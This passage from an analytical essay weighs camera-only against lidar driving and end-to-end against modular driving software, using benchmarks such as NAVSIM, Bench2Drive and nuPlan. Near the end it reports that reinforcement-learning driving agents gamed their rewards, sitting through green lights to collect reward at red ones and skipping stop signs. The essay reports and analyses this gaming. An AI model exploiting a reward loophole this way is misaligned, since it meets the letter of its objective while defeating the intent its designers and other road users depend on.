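| GoalFlow | Cameras and lidar | 85.7 |
| Hydra-MDP++ | Cameras | 86.6 |
| PRIX | Cameras | 87.8 |
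| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 88.1 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because the two systems differ only in the lidar input, which adds 0.2 points. PRIX and DiffusionDrive are also fairly similar. PRIX uses DiffusionDrive's method of generating paths and the same type of image network, but processes images differently. It comes within 0.3 points of DiffusionDrive's score and runs faster, at 57 frames a second against 45.

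Other design choices affected the score far more than adding lidar did. When Wozniak and colleagues removed the attention module from PRIX, its score fell to 76.4. When they trained it only to copy the recorded path, without the extra tasks of detecting objects and labelling the scene, it fell to 70.4. On this benchmark, a developer with limited time would gain much more from improving the camera network than from adding a lidar. This is fairly good evidence for Elluswamy's position, but only for ordinary driving over four seconds. The researchers say that PRIX remains vulnerable to bad weather, hidden objects and sensor failure.

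### What these tests can show about rare events

Waymo's examples of when lidar helps are a dust storm, a pedestrian behind a bus and a branch over a lens, and such events are too rare to show up in an average score. The long routes in Nguyen and colleagues' tests add up to about 72 kilometres, and the 220 routes of Bench2Drive to about 33. Suppose glare or fog makes a camera-only car crash once in 100,000 kilometres of normal traffic, and lidar would prevent all of those crashes. Researchers would have to repeat a representative 72-kilometre test about 1,400 times to expect one such crash.

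Simulators partly solve this problem by staging hazards. Every Bench2Drive route contains one, so researchers can test how a car copes with a pedestrian who steps into the road, however rarely that happens in reality. Poor visibility is harder to stage because the result depends on how accurately the simulator models each sensor. According to CARLA's documentation, its weather settings change only what the cameras capture, so simulated fog doesn't degrade the lidar as real fog does.

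That should favour lidar, but Sahu and colleagues found no gain from it in fog. On their roadworks routes, lidar raised the score by 2.2 points in clear weather and 2.6 in storms at night, but lowered it by 0.4 in fog at dusk. If lidar helped mainly in poor visibility, fog should have produced a clear gain. However, each figure rests on only about 70 routes, and the separate lidar that controlled the speed could have prevented many of the collisions that fog might otherwise have caused. The original TransFuser tests included rain and darkness but no fog, so they can't show whether lidar helps there.

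Benchmarks that use real recordings avoid errors in simulated sensors but have other gaps. NAVSIM replays drives that a person completed, and its four-second plans are too short for a small error in distance to build up into a crash. A Waymo benchmark concentrates on rare and dangerous situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. These are much closer to what the dispute is about, but the benchmark supplies only camera images, so Nguyen and colleagues had to remove the lidar and radar from their system to enter it.

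## Hand-designed modules between seeing and deciding

A car can have every useful sensor and still drive badly if the measurements never reach the software that makes the decision. In a modular system, they pass through interfaces that people designed, typically a list of boxes representing detected objects and their speeds. Such a list can lose information but can't add any, so engineers need another reason to keep it.

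### What a list of boxes leaves out

An entry in the list usually gives an object's class, position, size, direction and speed. For a pedestrian, that leaves out where they are looking and whether one foot is already off the kerb. Kapse (2026) argues more generally in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a box and a class label omit scene context that later modules could have used. Engineers can add a field for gaze or posture, but they have to think of each field beforehand.

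The list may also leave out the perception software's probability estimates. Suppose the software estimates a 40% chance that a pedestrian is about to cross, and writes "standing" because that is more likely. If a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless slowdown, the car should slow down whenever the chance of crossing exceeds about 1%. But the planner receives only "standing", as it would if the chance were 0.1%, so the car doesn't slow down.

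The obvious fix is for modules to pass on probabilities, and many modular systems do. This becomes hard to manage because road users react to one another, so their manoeuvres have to be considered together. Twenty road users with three possible manoeuvres each make about 3.5 billion combinations, so engineers have to simplify. In a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy accepted that passing on probabilities is technically possible but said, "I don't think in practice it works very well."

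An early error can also pass through later modules that work as designed. Suppose a cyclist is 3 metres to the side of the car's path and moving towards it at 1 metre per second, and the car will reach the point where the cyclist will cross in 3 seconds. The perception software measures the cyclist's speed as half a metre per second. The prediction software multiplies speed by time and predicts that the cyclist will be 1.5 metres from the path when the car passes. The planner requires a gap of 1 metre, so the car keeps going and hits the cyclist. Neither later module had the images, so neither could detect that the cyclist was pedalling hard.

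### Elluswamy's case for end-to-end learning

Tesla used to build modular software too, because it was easier to debug. The first reason Elluswamy (2025) gave for abandoning it, in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, was that human values are hard to write down. A car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard, and the right choice depends on the speed and situation. He knew of no formula for what passengers want, but a network can learn it from how people drive.

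He also called the boundary between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and said it can lose critical information. In a post on X, which Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reported, he added that in Tesla's network "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". A gradient shows how much the error would change if training adjusted each number in the network slightly. Let θ be a number in the perception software, z what that software passes on, a the car's action and E the driving error. By the chain rule,

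dE/dθ = dE/da × da/dz × dz/dθ.

If z is a yes-or-no verdict such as "pedestrian", a tiny change in θ almost never changes it. The last factor is then zero, which makes the whole product zero, so driving errors can't correct the perception software. The software learns only from its own detection score, which may penalise a missed car behind a fence as heavily as a missed car straight ahead. If z consists of learned numbers that vary smoothly with θ, driving errors can correct the software. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, likewise describes the benefit of end-to-end systems over modular ones as optimising features jointly for perception and planning.

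Elluswamy's remaining reasons are more practical. A single network takes about the same time to process every frame, while the delay in branching modular software depends on the scene. He also expects a single network to improve steadily with more data and computation. In his February 2026 talk, he called this being "on the right side of the bitter lesson".

### The puddle

His favourite example is a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through it or go round it by entering the oncoming lane. A conventional planner gives each option a cost and chooses the one with the lower cost. If an engineer sets the cost of entering the oncoming lane at 100 and the cost of a puddle at 10, the car drives through every puddle, however deep. If the engineer lowers the first cost to 5, the car goes round every puddle, even one just before a blind bend.

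The engineer could add a condition that the car may go round the puddle only if the object list contains no oncoming vehicle. But the list is empty both when the road is clear for 300 metres and when a bend hides everything beyond 40 metres, so the planner also needs a measure of how far the car can see. If going round takes 5 seconds at 10 metres per second, and an oncoming car might be doing 20, the two cars together cover 150 metres, so the car needs to see at least that much empty road. The engineer also has to account for how deep the puddle is and whether a car behind has started to overtake, and each new condition interacts with the others. Elluswamy concluded that the car has to weigh the whole scene at once.

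The example is better evidence for learning the trade-off than for removing the interface. An engineer could fix the visibility problem by adding a map of visibly free space to the list of objects. A planner could learn the trade-off from human drivers while still using that list as input.

Elluswamy's clips of birds are a better argument against the interface. In one, a Tesla waits for the last of several chickens to cross a road. In another, it backs up and drives around geese that are standing still. He said that the cue lies in how the birds' legs move, and that nobody wants to build a "chicken leg detector". Tesla chose these clips, so we can't judge from them how reliably the network does this. The blogger qwagrox, in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, suspects that such a network merely links dark, reflective patches with steering, and might swerve just as readily for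 a sheet of black plastic. This is conjecture, but the puddle clip doesn't rule it out.

### Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument for meaningful steps

The best-developed theory on the other side comes from Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers and so also has a commercial interest in the question. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compared how many examples each approach needs when failures have to be extremely rare.

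If the acceptable failure rate is one in a billion examples, a system that fails twice as often still fails only once in 500 million examples on average. With far fewer examples than that, developers can't distinguish it from an acceptable one. They therefore need on the order of a billion examples just to validate an end-to-end system, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expected training to need several orders of magnitude more.

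A system with meaningful steps may escape this, because some accidents require several things to go wrong together. The car hits another vehicle, for example, only if that vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it:

P(failure) = P(dangerous position) × P(miss, given a dangerous position).

Developers can estimate the detector's miss rate from every vehicle the cameras record if they assume that it is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one elsewhere. This gives them far more examples than using only the vehicles in dangerous positions. The reason for the assumption is that dangerous vehicles are close and therefore large in the image.

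The general result covers a failure that happens only if T separate errors coincide. It assumes that the errors are nearly independent, meaning that the earlier errors make each further one at most c times as likely. If none of the errors occurs in m random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(failure) ≤ [4c × ln(T/δ) / m]ᵀ.

Suppose a system fails only if three detectors all miss the same vehicle, and none of them misses anything in 10 million examples. With c at 1.1 and δ at 5%, the bound is about 6 in a billion billion. For a single end-to-end system that makes no mistakes on the same examples, the bound is about 1.2 in a million.

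To cover the whole car, they added up the bounds for all its modules, doubled the sum, and added the probability that the car fails even though every module worked. This step assumes that all the modules work at least half the time. They assumed the last probability was close to zero, and gave a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure.

Nearly all the improvement comes from the independence assumption. Suppose two detectors each miss one vehicle in a million, but the second misses half of the vehicles that the first misses. Then both detectors miss the same vehicle one time in 2 million, not one in a trillion as independence would imply, and c is 500,000 instead of 1.1. Several detectors could all miss an object such as a white trailer against a bright sky. To check that c is small, developers would have to observe joint misses, which requires the data that the theorem was meant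 to make unnecessary.

Developers must also use the slow way to validate the probability that every module works and the car still crashes. This probability covers tyre explosions and every hazard that nobody wrote a module for. Failures caused by an interface that leaves out a relevant detail also count towards it.

The theorem also concerns validation, while the claim about training data is informal, and the paper contains no driving experiment. The multiplication doesn't always require steps that people can read. Two end-to-end networks with different sensors would get a similar bound if the car crashed only when both failed and their failures were nearly independent.

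### Networks that can't find the steps themselves

A year later, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tested whether intermediate steps make training easier. They generated small black-and-white images, each with one line sloping up or down. Each example consists of k images, and the correct answer is whether the number of downward slopes is even or odd. One network scores each image, and a second network combines the scores.

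In the end-to-end version, both networks learned only from the final answer. This worked for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 training steps. In the other version, the first network also learned from the correct slope of each image. This version trained for only 2,500 steps and quickly reached a good solution for every number of images tested.

The final answer is almost useless for teaching the first network. If one line slopes down, the total may still be even or odd, depending on the other lines. So a network that has begun to recognise slopes gets almost no useful correction from the final answer. According to the paper's analysis, the useful part of each correction shrinks exponentially as k grows. When the researchers measured it with three or more images, it was so small that random variation and rounding errors could hide it.

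*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) describes a similar breakdown when more modules are added on top of a handwritten-digit classifier and everything is trained together. With two extra modules, only 3 of 10 training runs learned to classify all the digits. With three, 1 in 10 did, and with four, none did.

Driving is much easier to learn end to end than counting slopes. A child in the road makes braking more likely almost whatever else is in the scene, so a network can learn something about children from the recorded braking alone. The experiments show that intermediate labels can determine whether training succeeds, but not that they do so for driving.

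Later theory also suggests that a lack of data is not the main problem. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies models that reach an answer through a chain of steps, as language models do when they reason in writing. If the training data show every step, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the length of the chain. If they show only the answer, it grows at most in proportion to the length, so ten steps might require about ten times as many examples as one, rather than exponentially more. These results establish how much data is enough in principle, but not whether ordinary training can find the solution, which is where the network with three images failed.

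Intermediate steps can make learning harder. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which learning the final answer takes no examples, while learning the individual step can take arbitrarily many. A rough equivalent in driving would be training a car to recognise the make of every parked vehicle when it only has to drive past them.

### Bias, variance and the long tail

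By 2024 Tesla was shipping an end-to-end system. Mobileye's Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) responded in a blog post, *Autonomous decisions*, which described the choice between hand-designed modules and end-to-end learning as a trade-off between approximation error (bias) and estimation error (variance). They argued that a "sensing state", a list of road users, lanes and obstacles, reduces variance but adds bias because it may not capture everything that matters. End-to-end learning removes that bias but needs enormous amounts of data to reduce the variance.

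They conceded that an end-to-end network has bias too, because it has to fit on the car's computer, and that an engineered system can reduce its bias by adding a subsystem that bypasses the sensing state. They cited Waymo as evidence that an engineered system's bias can be small enough for a safe driverless car.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz worried mainly about rare failures. In their example, a million cars each drive one hour a day, and 1,000 kinds of failure remain, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour. The fleet then has about one failure a day. To make failures ten times rarer, developers have to eliminate 900 kinds. They estimated that this takes around three years if developers eliminate one kind a day.

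On their own assumptions, it would take longer. Once developers have fixed half of the kinds of failure, a failure occurs only every second day, and by the end only every tenth day. The expected waits add up to about 2,300 days, or more than six years, assuming developers fix each failure immediately without causing a new one. But a fleet ten times the size would finish in under eight months. As Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz said, nobody knows what the real distribution of rare failures looks like.

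They also disputed that end-to-end learning gets rid of hand-written rules. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to remove such examples from its training data. In their view, engineers had moved the rules from the driving software to the data preparation, where bugs may be harder to find. This weakens Elluswamy's argument about values, since someone still has to decide which human habits the car should copy. But deleting bad examples is easier than writing a formula for comfortable braking.

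Some of Mobileye's objections to end-to-end systems concern regulation and maintenance rather than learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, argued that regulators should have a say in how fast a car passes a row of parked vehicles, from which a child might run out. They also wanted developers to be able to fix a reproducible mistake immediately without making the car worse elsewhere, and called end-to-end systems "an engineering nightmare" in that respect. In June 2026, Elluswamy made nearly the opposite claim, that training one large model on all the difficult cases together avoids breaking one behaviour while fixing another. Neither side published figures with these claims.

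### Sutton's likely answer, and when it would hold

Sutton has not commented on Mobileye's argument, but his essay suggests a reply. If end-to-end learning needs 100 times as much data and computation, that rules it out this year for a company with a fixed budget. The difference matters much less once both are 100 times cheaper, while the hand-designed interface will still limit the car. This reply seems good for ordinary driving, since fleets record more ordinary driving than any company can use.

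Rare events are harder, because cheaper computation doesn't make them happen more often. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet produces about 500 years of driving a day, or 4.4 million hours. The fleet would encounter a once-in-a-billion-hours event about every 230 days, so collecting 100 examples would take over 60 years, or over six years with ten times as many cars.

Extra data may also help less than one would expect. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, analysed a small artificial network that meets one common kind of example and many rare ones. The common kind has two equally correct answers, as when a driver could reasonably pass an obstacle on either side, and each recording contains only one. The network therefore keeps receiving random corrections from common examples even after it has learned everything they can teach. For a rare example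 with probability p, the useful corrections after T training steps add up to about pT, and the random ones to about √(T/d), where d is the number of input values. The useful part dominates only when

T > 1/(d × p²), roughly.

An event that is ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as many steps. This holds if the network trains on events as often as they occur in traffic, but developers can select data to make rare events more common. If a one-in-a-million event makes up one in 10,000 training examples, the formula gives 10,000 times fewer steps. Tesla selects data using software in its cars that looks for unusual situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present the result as a warning against simply collecting more data, not as proof that end-to-end learning fails.

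Sutton's answer could still hold for rare events if driving systems can use computation to practise them in simulation. Elluswamy showed Tesla's learned simulator changing a recorded scene so that another vehicle cut in front of the car. This works for hazards the simulator can produce realistically, but perhaps less well for hazards that engineers haven't thought of and that don't appear in the recordings.

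It could also hold if a rare event resembles common ones. In one of his clips, a car ahead skids, hits a barrier and bounces back into the lane, and the Tesla starts to brake firmly before the impact. A network may be able to learn this from many smaller skids. Mobileye's position makes most sense for events that don't resemble common ones and that no simulator reproduces.

### Modules that train together

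Many designs fall between fixed modules and no modules. The research system UniAD keeps separate modules, but they pass on learned numbers instead of finished lists. It represents each road user with a set of numbers, called a query, that can hold more information than a box and a speed. The planner can also use the grid of camera features directly, so it may still pick up details that the tracking module misses.

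In principle, driving errors can then correct every module. But Holtz and colleagues report that UniAD needed so much memory that its developers trained it in two stages and, in the second, froze the layers that build the camera grid, so driving errors could not change how it processed the images. This limit came from the available computing power, so it is the kind that Sutton expects to disappear. BevAD needs much less memory and can be trained end to end.

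### Objects and lanes as extra training targets

A network can also learn about objects without having to drive by a list of them. The early layers feed two branches, one for driving and one that predicts objects or lanes, and training minimises a combined error:

total error = driving error + λ × object error.

The number λ sets how much weight the object branch's error gets in training. Both branches' errors adjust the shared early layers, which encourages those layers to represent objects. The driving branch can still use any other information in them, including details that an object list would leave out. Driving doesn't require the object branch, so developers can remove it from the finished car.

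Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz use tractors to explain why a network benefits from a branch that detects objects. Cameras record tractors at the roadside far more often than directly ahead. If only one sighting in 1,000 is directly ahead, a network that learns from steering and braking alone gets one useful example for every 1,000 that an object branch gets. Training the object branch also trains the shared layers to recognise tractors, including one that blocks the road. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspect that Tesla bought 2,000 lidars to produce accurate labels for such a branch.

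The two companies are close on this point. Elluswamy says Tesla's network can predict objects, traffic lights, road boundaries and 3D structure. He calls these outputs "auxiliary" but helpful for predicting the right action, and engineers use them to find out why the car did something odd. So Tesla still uses some human concepts, but the driving decision no longer depends on them.

Other companies now describe their systems as mixtures too. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) calls the company's design a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built parts, and GM's *Compound AI* says the company will keep end-to-end learning while "reintroducing structure where it matters most".

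### Waymo's three benefits

Waymo's car uses human-readable objects and lanes while driving, alongside the learned numbers, rather than only as extra training targets. Training can still use driving errors to correct the whole network. Waymo claims three benefits for this structured part.

The first is checking plans on the road. If the system lists a child's position and expected path, a separate program can calculate how close a planned route comes to the child and reject the route if the gap is too small. However, the check depends on the list being accurate, and if the child is missing from it, the program may approve a route that hits the child.

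The second claimed benefit is simulation that takes less computation, which would mainly help learning. The reduction Dolgov described could be large, since a compact description of fifty road users, with ten numbers each, has 500 numbers, while a single 5-megapixel colour image has 15 million. Waymo can also generate camera and lidar data from the compact description when the details matter. Simulation is used for testing too, so part of the benefit is in verification.

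Waymo calls the third benefit "verifiable feedback". With explicit positions, a program can calculate whether a simulated car hit something, ran a red light or came too close to a cyclist. These checks can provide a reward for reinforcement learning or verify finished software. Tesla has a similar need, because Elluswamy wants to let the car drive for a long time in generated video and confirm that it doesn't collide with anything, which requires a program that can recognise a collision.

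None of the three arguments is that the car chooses better manoeuvres because its planner can read a list of objects. Waymo gives no figures for them and describes no experiment that removes the structured part. The argument about verification is easier to accept without such an experiment, because a program can't calculate the distance to a child if it doesn't have the child's position. The argument about learning depends on how much practice the list saves and what the simplified simulation leaves out, and both need to be measured.

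### Experiments that remove intermediate tasks

The available experiments test extra training targets, not Waymo's design. Holtz and colleagues started from an earlier driving model that was also trained to detect objects, draw maps and predict which areas would be occupied. They kept object detection and removed the other tasks because, in "initial tests", those tasks did not demonstrably improve closed-loop driving and slowed training considerably. They published no figures for those tests, so this finding is less certain than their measurements of the planner's input.

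BevAD still did well without the other tasks. On the NAVSIM benchmark it scored 86.6, against 83.4 for UniAD and 84.0 for ParaDrive, the design it is based on. Both of those also learned maps and occupancy. Results on Bench2Drive, the set of short simulated routes, show no clear benefit from having more targets either:

| System | Extra training targets | Routes completed without an infraction |
|---|---|---|
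| UniAD | Objects, maps | 16.4% |
| Hydra-NeXt | None | 50.0% |
| SimLingo | Language | 67.3% |
| TransFuser++ | Objects, maps, pixel classes, depth | 67.3% |
| HiP-AD | Objects, maps | 69.1% |
| BevAD | Objects | 72.7% |

These systems also differ in their sensors, demonstrations and amounts of training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the targets. It does show that a system can drive fairly well in this simulator without any targets, and that a system with two of them can still drive badly.

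The PRIX planner did much worse on NAVSIM when Wozniak and colleagues removed all its extra tasks, including object detection. BevAD kept object detection and trained on it for four passes through the data before learning to plan. The results may differ because a network needs some help learning to recognise objects, but gains little from further tasks once it has that help. Hydra-NeXt's result suggests that even this help isn't always necessary.

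BevAD's gain from compressing its camera grid before planning seems to contradict Elluswamy's warning about bottlenecks. Holtz and colleagues also tested a version that built a coarse grid from the start and gave the planner 375 tokens, as many as the best compressed version. The success rate fell from 57.4% to 40.4%, and the car left its lane or hit fixed objects about seven times as often. Compression helped only when the network first built a detailed grid and then learned what to keep.

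## Maps, traffic rules and classical control

Besides object lists, driving systems have other parts that people usually call hand-engineered. Many cars carry a map from an earlier survey drive, follow hand-coded traffic rules, and steer with control formulas much older than deep learning. The checklist gives different results for these parts. A map adds measurements the car would otherwise lack, a controller adds none, and traffic law is an odd case in between.

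### Whether the car can overrule its map

An HD map can show a junction behind a hill or lane markings under snow, which the car couldn't work out from its own sensors at that moment, however well it was trained. But the map may be out of date.

At Tesla's 2019 event, in remarks that Miller quotes, Musk argued that if a car needs the map, any change to the street will break it, and if it doesn't, the company is wasting its time. He called map-dependent systems "extremely brittle".

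The dilemma leaves out a map that often helps but that the car can drive without. Waymo describes its own map this way, saying it helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and frees the onboard computer to process whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. It also says it updates its maps continuously. But Waymo uses the maps to speed up validation before it carries passengers, so its business may depend on them even if its cars could drive some streets without them.

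Whether a map makes a car brittle depends on how the software weighs it against sensor data. Suppose one stretch of road in 1,000 has changed since the last survey. The cameras detect a change on 90% of the stretches that have changed and falsely detect one on 0.1% of those that haven't. A detection multiplies the odds of a real change by 0.9/0.001 = 900, from 1:999 to 900:999, which is a probability of 47%. If the lidar also detects a change, with the same reliability and independent errors, the odds rise to about 811:1. A car that combines evidence this way might slow down after the first detection and leave the mapped lane after the second. A car with a fixed rule to stay in the mapped lane would do neither, however many sensors detected a change.

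### When the mapped lane is unusable

Good evidence on how self-driving cars perform with wrong maps is hard to find. Waymo gives no figures for how its cars drive where the map is out of date. Researchers often test planners in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. But *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) points out that nuPlan assumes a perfect map and perfect perception.

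The nearest substitute is InterPlan, a set of 80 nuPlan scenes that researchers altered to include hazards such as roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers. The map is correct, but the mapped lane is often blocked. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, considers only paths within a metre of its lane's centreline. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) report that it scored 18 out of 100 in construction zones, 9 when it had to overtake a parked vehicle and 0 when it had to avoid crashed cars.

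In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) traced many of these failures to the way PDM-Closed uses its map. The planner chooses its lane at the start of a scene and never updates that choice, a limitation acknowledged in a to-do note in the published code. Their rule-based planner, RAD, searches the map again at every step and can use neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones. If the way is blocked, it also relaxes its penalties for leaving the drivable area or driving against traffic. RAD scored 72 on InterPlan, against 42 for PDM-Closed. Musk was right that such systems can be brittle, but most of the improvement here came from changing the rules for using the map while keeping the map itself.

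A car without a stored map has to estimate the road's layout from its sensors, and that estimate can be wrong too. In *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) studied the camera-only version of TransFuser, which estimates a map as it drives. In most of its failures, the car left the road by a few decimetres where its estimated map still showed road.

The researchers reduced these failures by using the real map only in training. They added a second output stage to the network and trained it to keep the car at least 15 centimetres from the mapped road edge. This stage, with a switch that controls when it is used, cut the number of scenes with a crash or road exit from 90 to 57, out of 3,625. The finished car doesn't need the map, much as the cars Tesla sells don't need the lidar on its training vehicles.

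### How PDM-Closed plans

PDM-Closed is probably the best-known argument for hand-written driving rules. Dauner and colleagues built their entry to the 2023 nuPlan challenge around it and beat 24 other entries, many of them learned. The winning entry also had a learned module that improved its long-range forecast of the human driver's path, but nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, and those came from the rules. The organisers' report, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), also describes the best entry in the interactive tests as mostly rule-based.

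The planner repeats most of these steps throughout the drive:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes to follow. (This is the step it performs only once.)
2. It assumes that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction.
3. It generates 15 proposals by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three lines: the lane's centre, one metre to the left and one metre to the right.
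4. It simulates four seconds of each proposal, including how closely the car's controller would follow it.
5. It scores the results and picks the best. If even that one leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

Within each proposal, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets the speed:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the target gap. Engineers choose the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ. Suppose a is 1 metre per second squared, δ is 4, the car is doing 10 metres per second with a target speed of 15, and the target gap is 20 metres. At a gap of 40 metres, the car accelerates at 0.55 metres per second squared. At 20 metres it slows very gently, and at 10 metres it brakes at 3.2 metres per second squared.

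The planner scores each proposal by taking a weighted average of progress, comfort, time to collision, and obedience to speed limits and driving direction. It then multiplies that average by penalties for a collision, leaving the road or failing to make progress. Suppose a parked car sticks out slightly into the lane. The proposals along the centre and to the right have to stop behind it, so they score badly on progress. A proposal a metre to the left gets past, and the planner chooses it. If the parked car blocks the whole lane, all 15 proposals stop, and the car waits until the obstacle is gone.

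PDM-Closed partly follows Sutton's advice, since it searches through possible futures and search is one of the two methods he recommends. Like Deep Blue, it combines search with a hand-written way of judging the results, though 15 proposals hardly count as massive search. Sutton's warning applies more to the fixed list of proposals and the hand-set weights than to the search itself.

More search can help if the extra proposals are different enough. *TerraZero* (2026), which introduces a learned competitor, reports results for SPDM, an expanded version of PDM-Closed. SPDM scored 42 on InterPlan with 15 proposals per step and 63.7 with 60. On ordinary scenes, the larger search lowered its score slightly, from 92.3 to 91.6.

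Search also depends on what the planner knows about other road users. PDM-Closed normally assumes that they will keep moving as they are. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), its score on ordinary scenes fell from 92.3 to 40.3 when it received no predictions of their movements. But the simple assumption worked nearly as well as perfect predictions, which raised the score on these scenes only from 92.8 to 93.8 in replayed traffic, the one setting where the researchers could test them.

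### A benchmark that suits the planner

The standard comparison uses Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes lasting 15 seconds each. For the reactive version, in which simulated vehicles respond to the car under test, Ghosh and colleagues report scores of 92.1 for PDM-Closed and between 77 and 83 for purely learned planners. The best hybrid in their comparison, which adds rule-based refinement to a learned model called Diffusion Planner, scores 92.9.

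They also list 93.7 for replayed human driving, but this seems to be the score for the non-reactive version, in which all traffic replays its recorded movements. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.5 for the human replay in that version and only 80.3 in the reactive one. The replayed car crashes more in the reactive version because it can't respond when other cars depart from their recorded movements. The reactive test therefore has no proper human score to compare planners with.

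A more serious objection, which Dauner and colleagues acknowledge, is that PDM-Closed's scoring function "closely resembles" nuPlan's own. In effect, the planner chooses the best of its 15 proposals using nearly the same criteria that nuPlan uses to score it. The purely learned planners in this comparison were trained to copy human drivers, which is a different goal.

The two goals can conflict. Dauner and colleagues trained a small network to predict a human driver's path from only the car's current motion. Adding the car's motion over the previous two seconds raised the network's open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. Adding the lane's centreline from the map, instead of the past motion, raised the open-loop score to 85 but the closed-loop score only to 54.

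The simulated traffic may favour PDM-Closed too, because it follows the same IDM formula that the planner uses for its own proposals. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model trained on recorded traffic to control the vehicles that interact most with the test car.

| Scenes and planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes, PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 |
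| Random scenes, Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| Hard scenes, PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Hard scenes, Diffusion Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |

PDM-Closed kept a much smaller lead on the random scenes and lost its lead on the hard ones, so part of the original gap came from the traffic. The new traffic may instead favor planners trained to imitate recorded drivers, because the vehicles that interact less with the test car still replay their recordings. Peng and colleagues also kept nuPlan's scoring, so their experiment doesn't address the objection to that scoring.

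### Learned planners catch up

More recent learned planners don't copy people. Gigaflow and TerraZero learn by self-play, in which copies of one network drive among each other in simulation and learn from rewards. CaRL also learns from rewards, but it drives among simulated traffic rather than copies of itself. Mosaic uses a hand-written score to choose between paths that PDM-Closed and a mostly learned planner propose at every step. RAD-LAD adds a small language model's plan to RAD's own proposals.

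| Planner | Approach | Ordinary scenes (Val14, reactive) | Unusual scenes (InterPlan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules and search | 92.1 | 42 |
| RAD | Rules and a wider search | 92.3 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.8 | 25 |
| RAD-LAD | RAD and a language model | 92.4 | 74 |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and a mostly learned planner | 94.2 | 54 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 90.6 | – |
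| Gigaflow | Self-play | 93.8 | – |
| TerraZero | Self-play | 94.2 | 71 |

On ordinary scenes, the fully learned planner TerraZero now beats PDM-Closed by two points, so the 2023 ranking no longer holds. Sutton would presumably like its approach, which uses a network of only 3.5 million parameters, no human demonstrations and a simulator that generates millions of steps of driving experience a second. But Mosaic, which relies on hand-written rules throughout, trails TerraZero by only 0.01 points.

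*TerraZero* reports outscoring every earlier planner in its comparison on unusual scenes, but it leaves out RAD and RAD-LAD, which score slightly higher. With 80 scenes, changing one from a complete failure to a perfect score raises the average by 1.25 points, so TerraZero and RAD are about level.

These results suggest that rule-based planners led early on partly because they planned for a good score, while learned planners copied people. The networks caught up once researchers trained them with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, which are close to what nuPlan measures. TerraZero's training also included randomly generated roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers, and the vehicles around it followed the IDM formula, as nuPlan's traffic does. The criticism that the benchmark suits PDM-Closed therefore also applies to TerraZero, its newest competitor.

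### Traffic rules as rewards

People have to write traffic rules into the training of a planner like TerraZero, even though it doesn't need a list of rules while it drives. Its simulator registers a violation when a car crosses the stop line on red, and it requires cars to stay below a set speed for a while at a stop sign. Each violation reduces the reward.

A carelessly worded reward creates loopholes. Jaeger and colleagues describe an older reward that a simulated car earned by standing still at a red light. Because the simulator's lights stayed red for long periods and green only briefly, some networks learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars by self-play on the HD map of a real city. Their cars also exploited the reward at traffic lights, and it gave them no reason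 to stop at stop signs.

Another problem with the older reward was that it gave the car continuous hints, based on hand-written rules, about the right speed, position and direction. Jaeger and colleagues replaced it with a simpler reward for the share of the route completed. Speeding and similar offences reduce the reward, and a collision ends the drive. They then compared the two rewards at different batch sizes, meaning the amount of simulated experience used for each training update. The figures are driving scores in CARLA, averaged over five training runs.

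| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with hints from rules | 34 | 2 |
| Simple | 21 | 38 |

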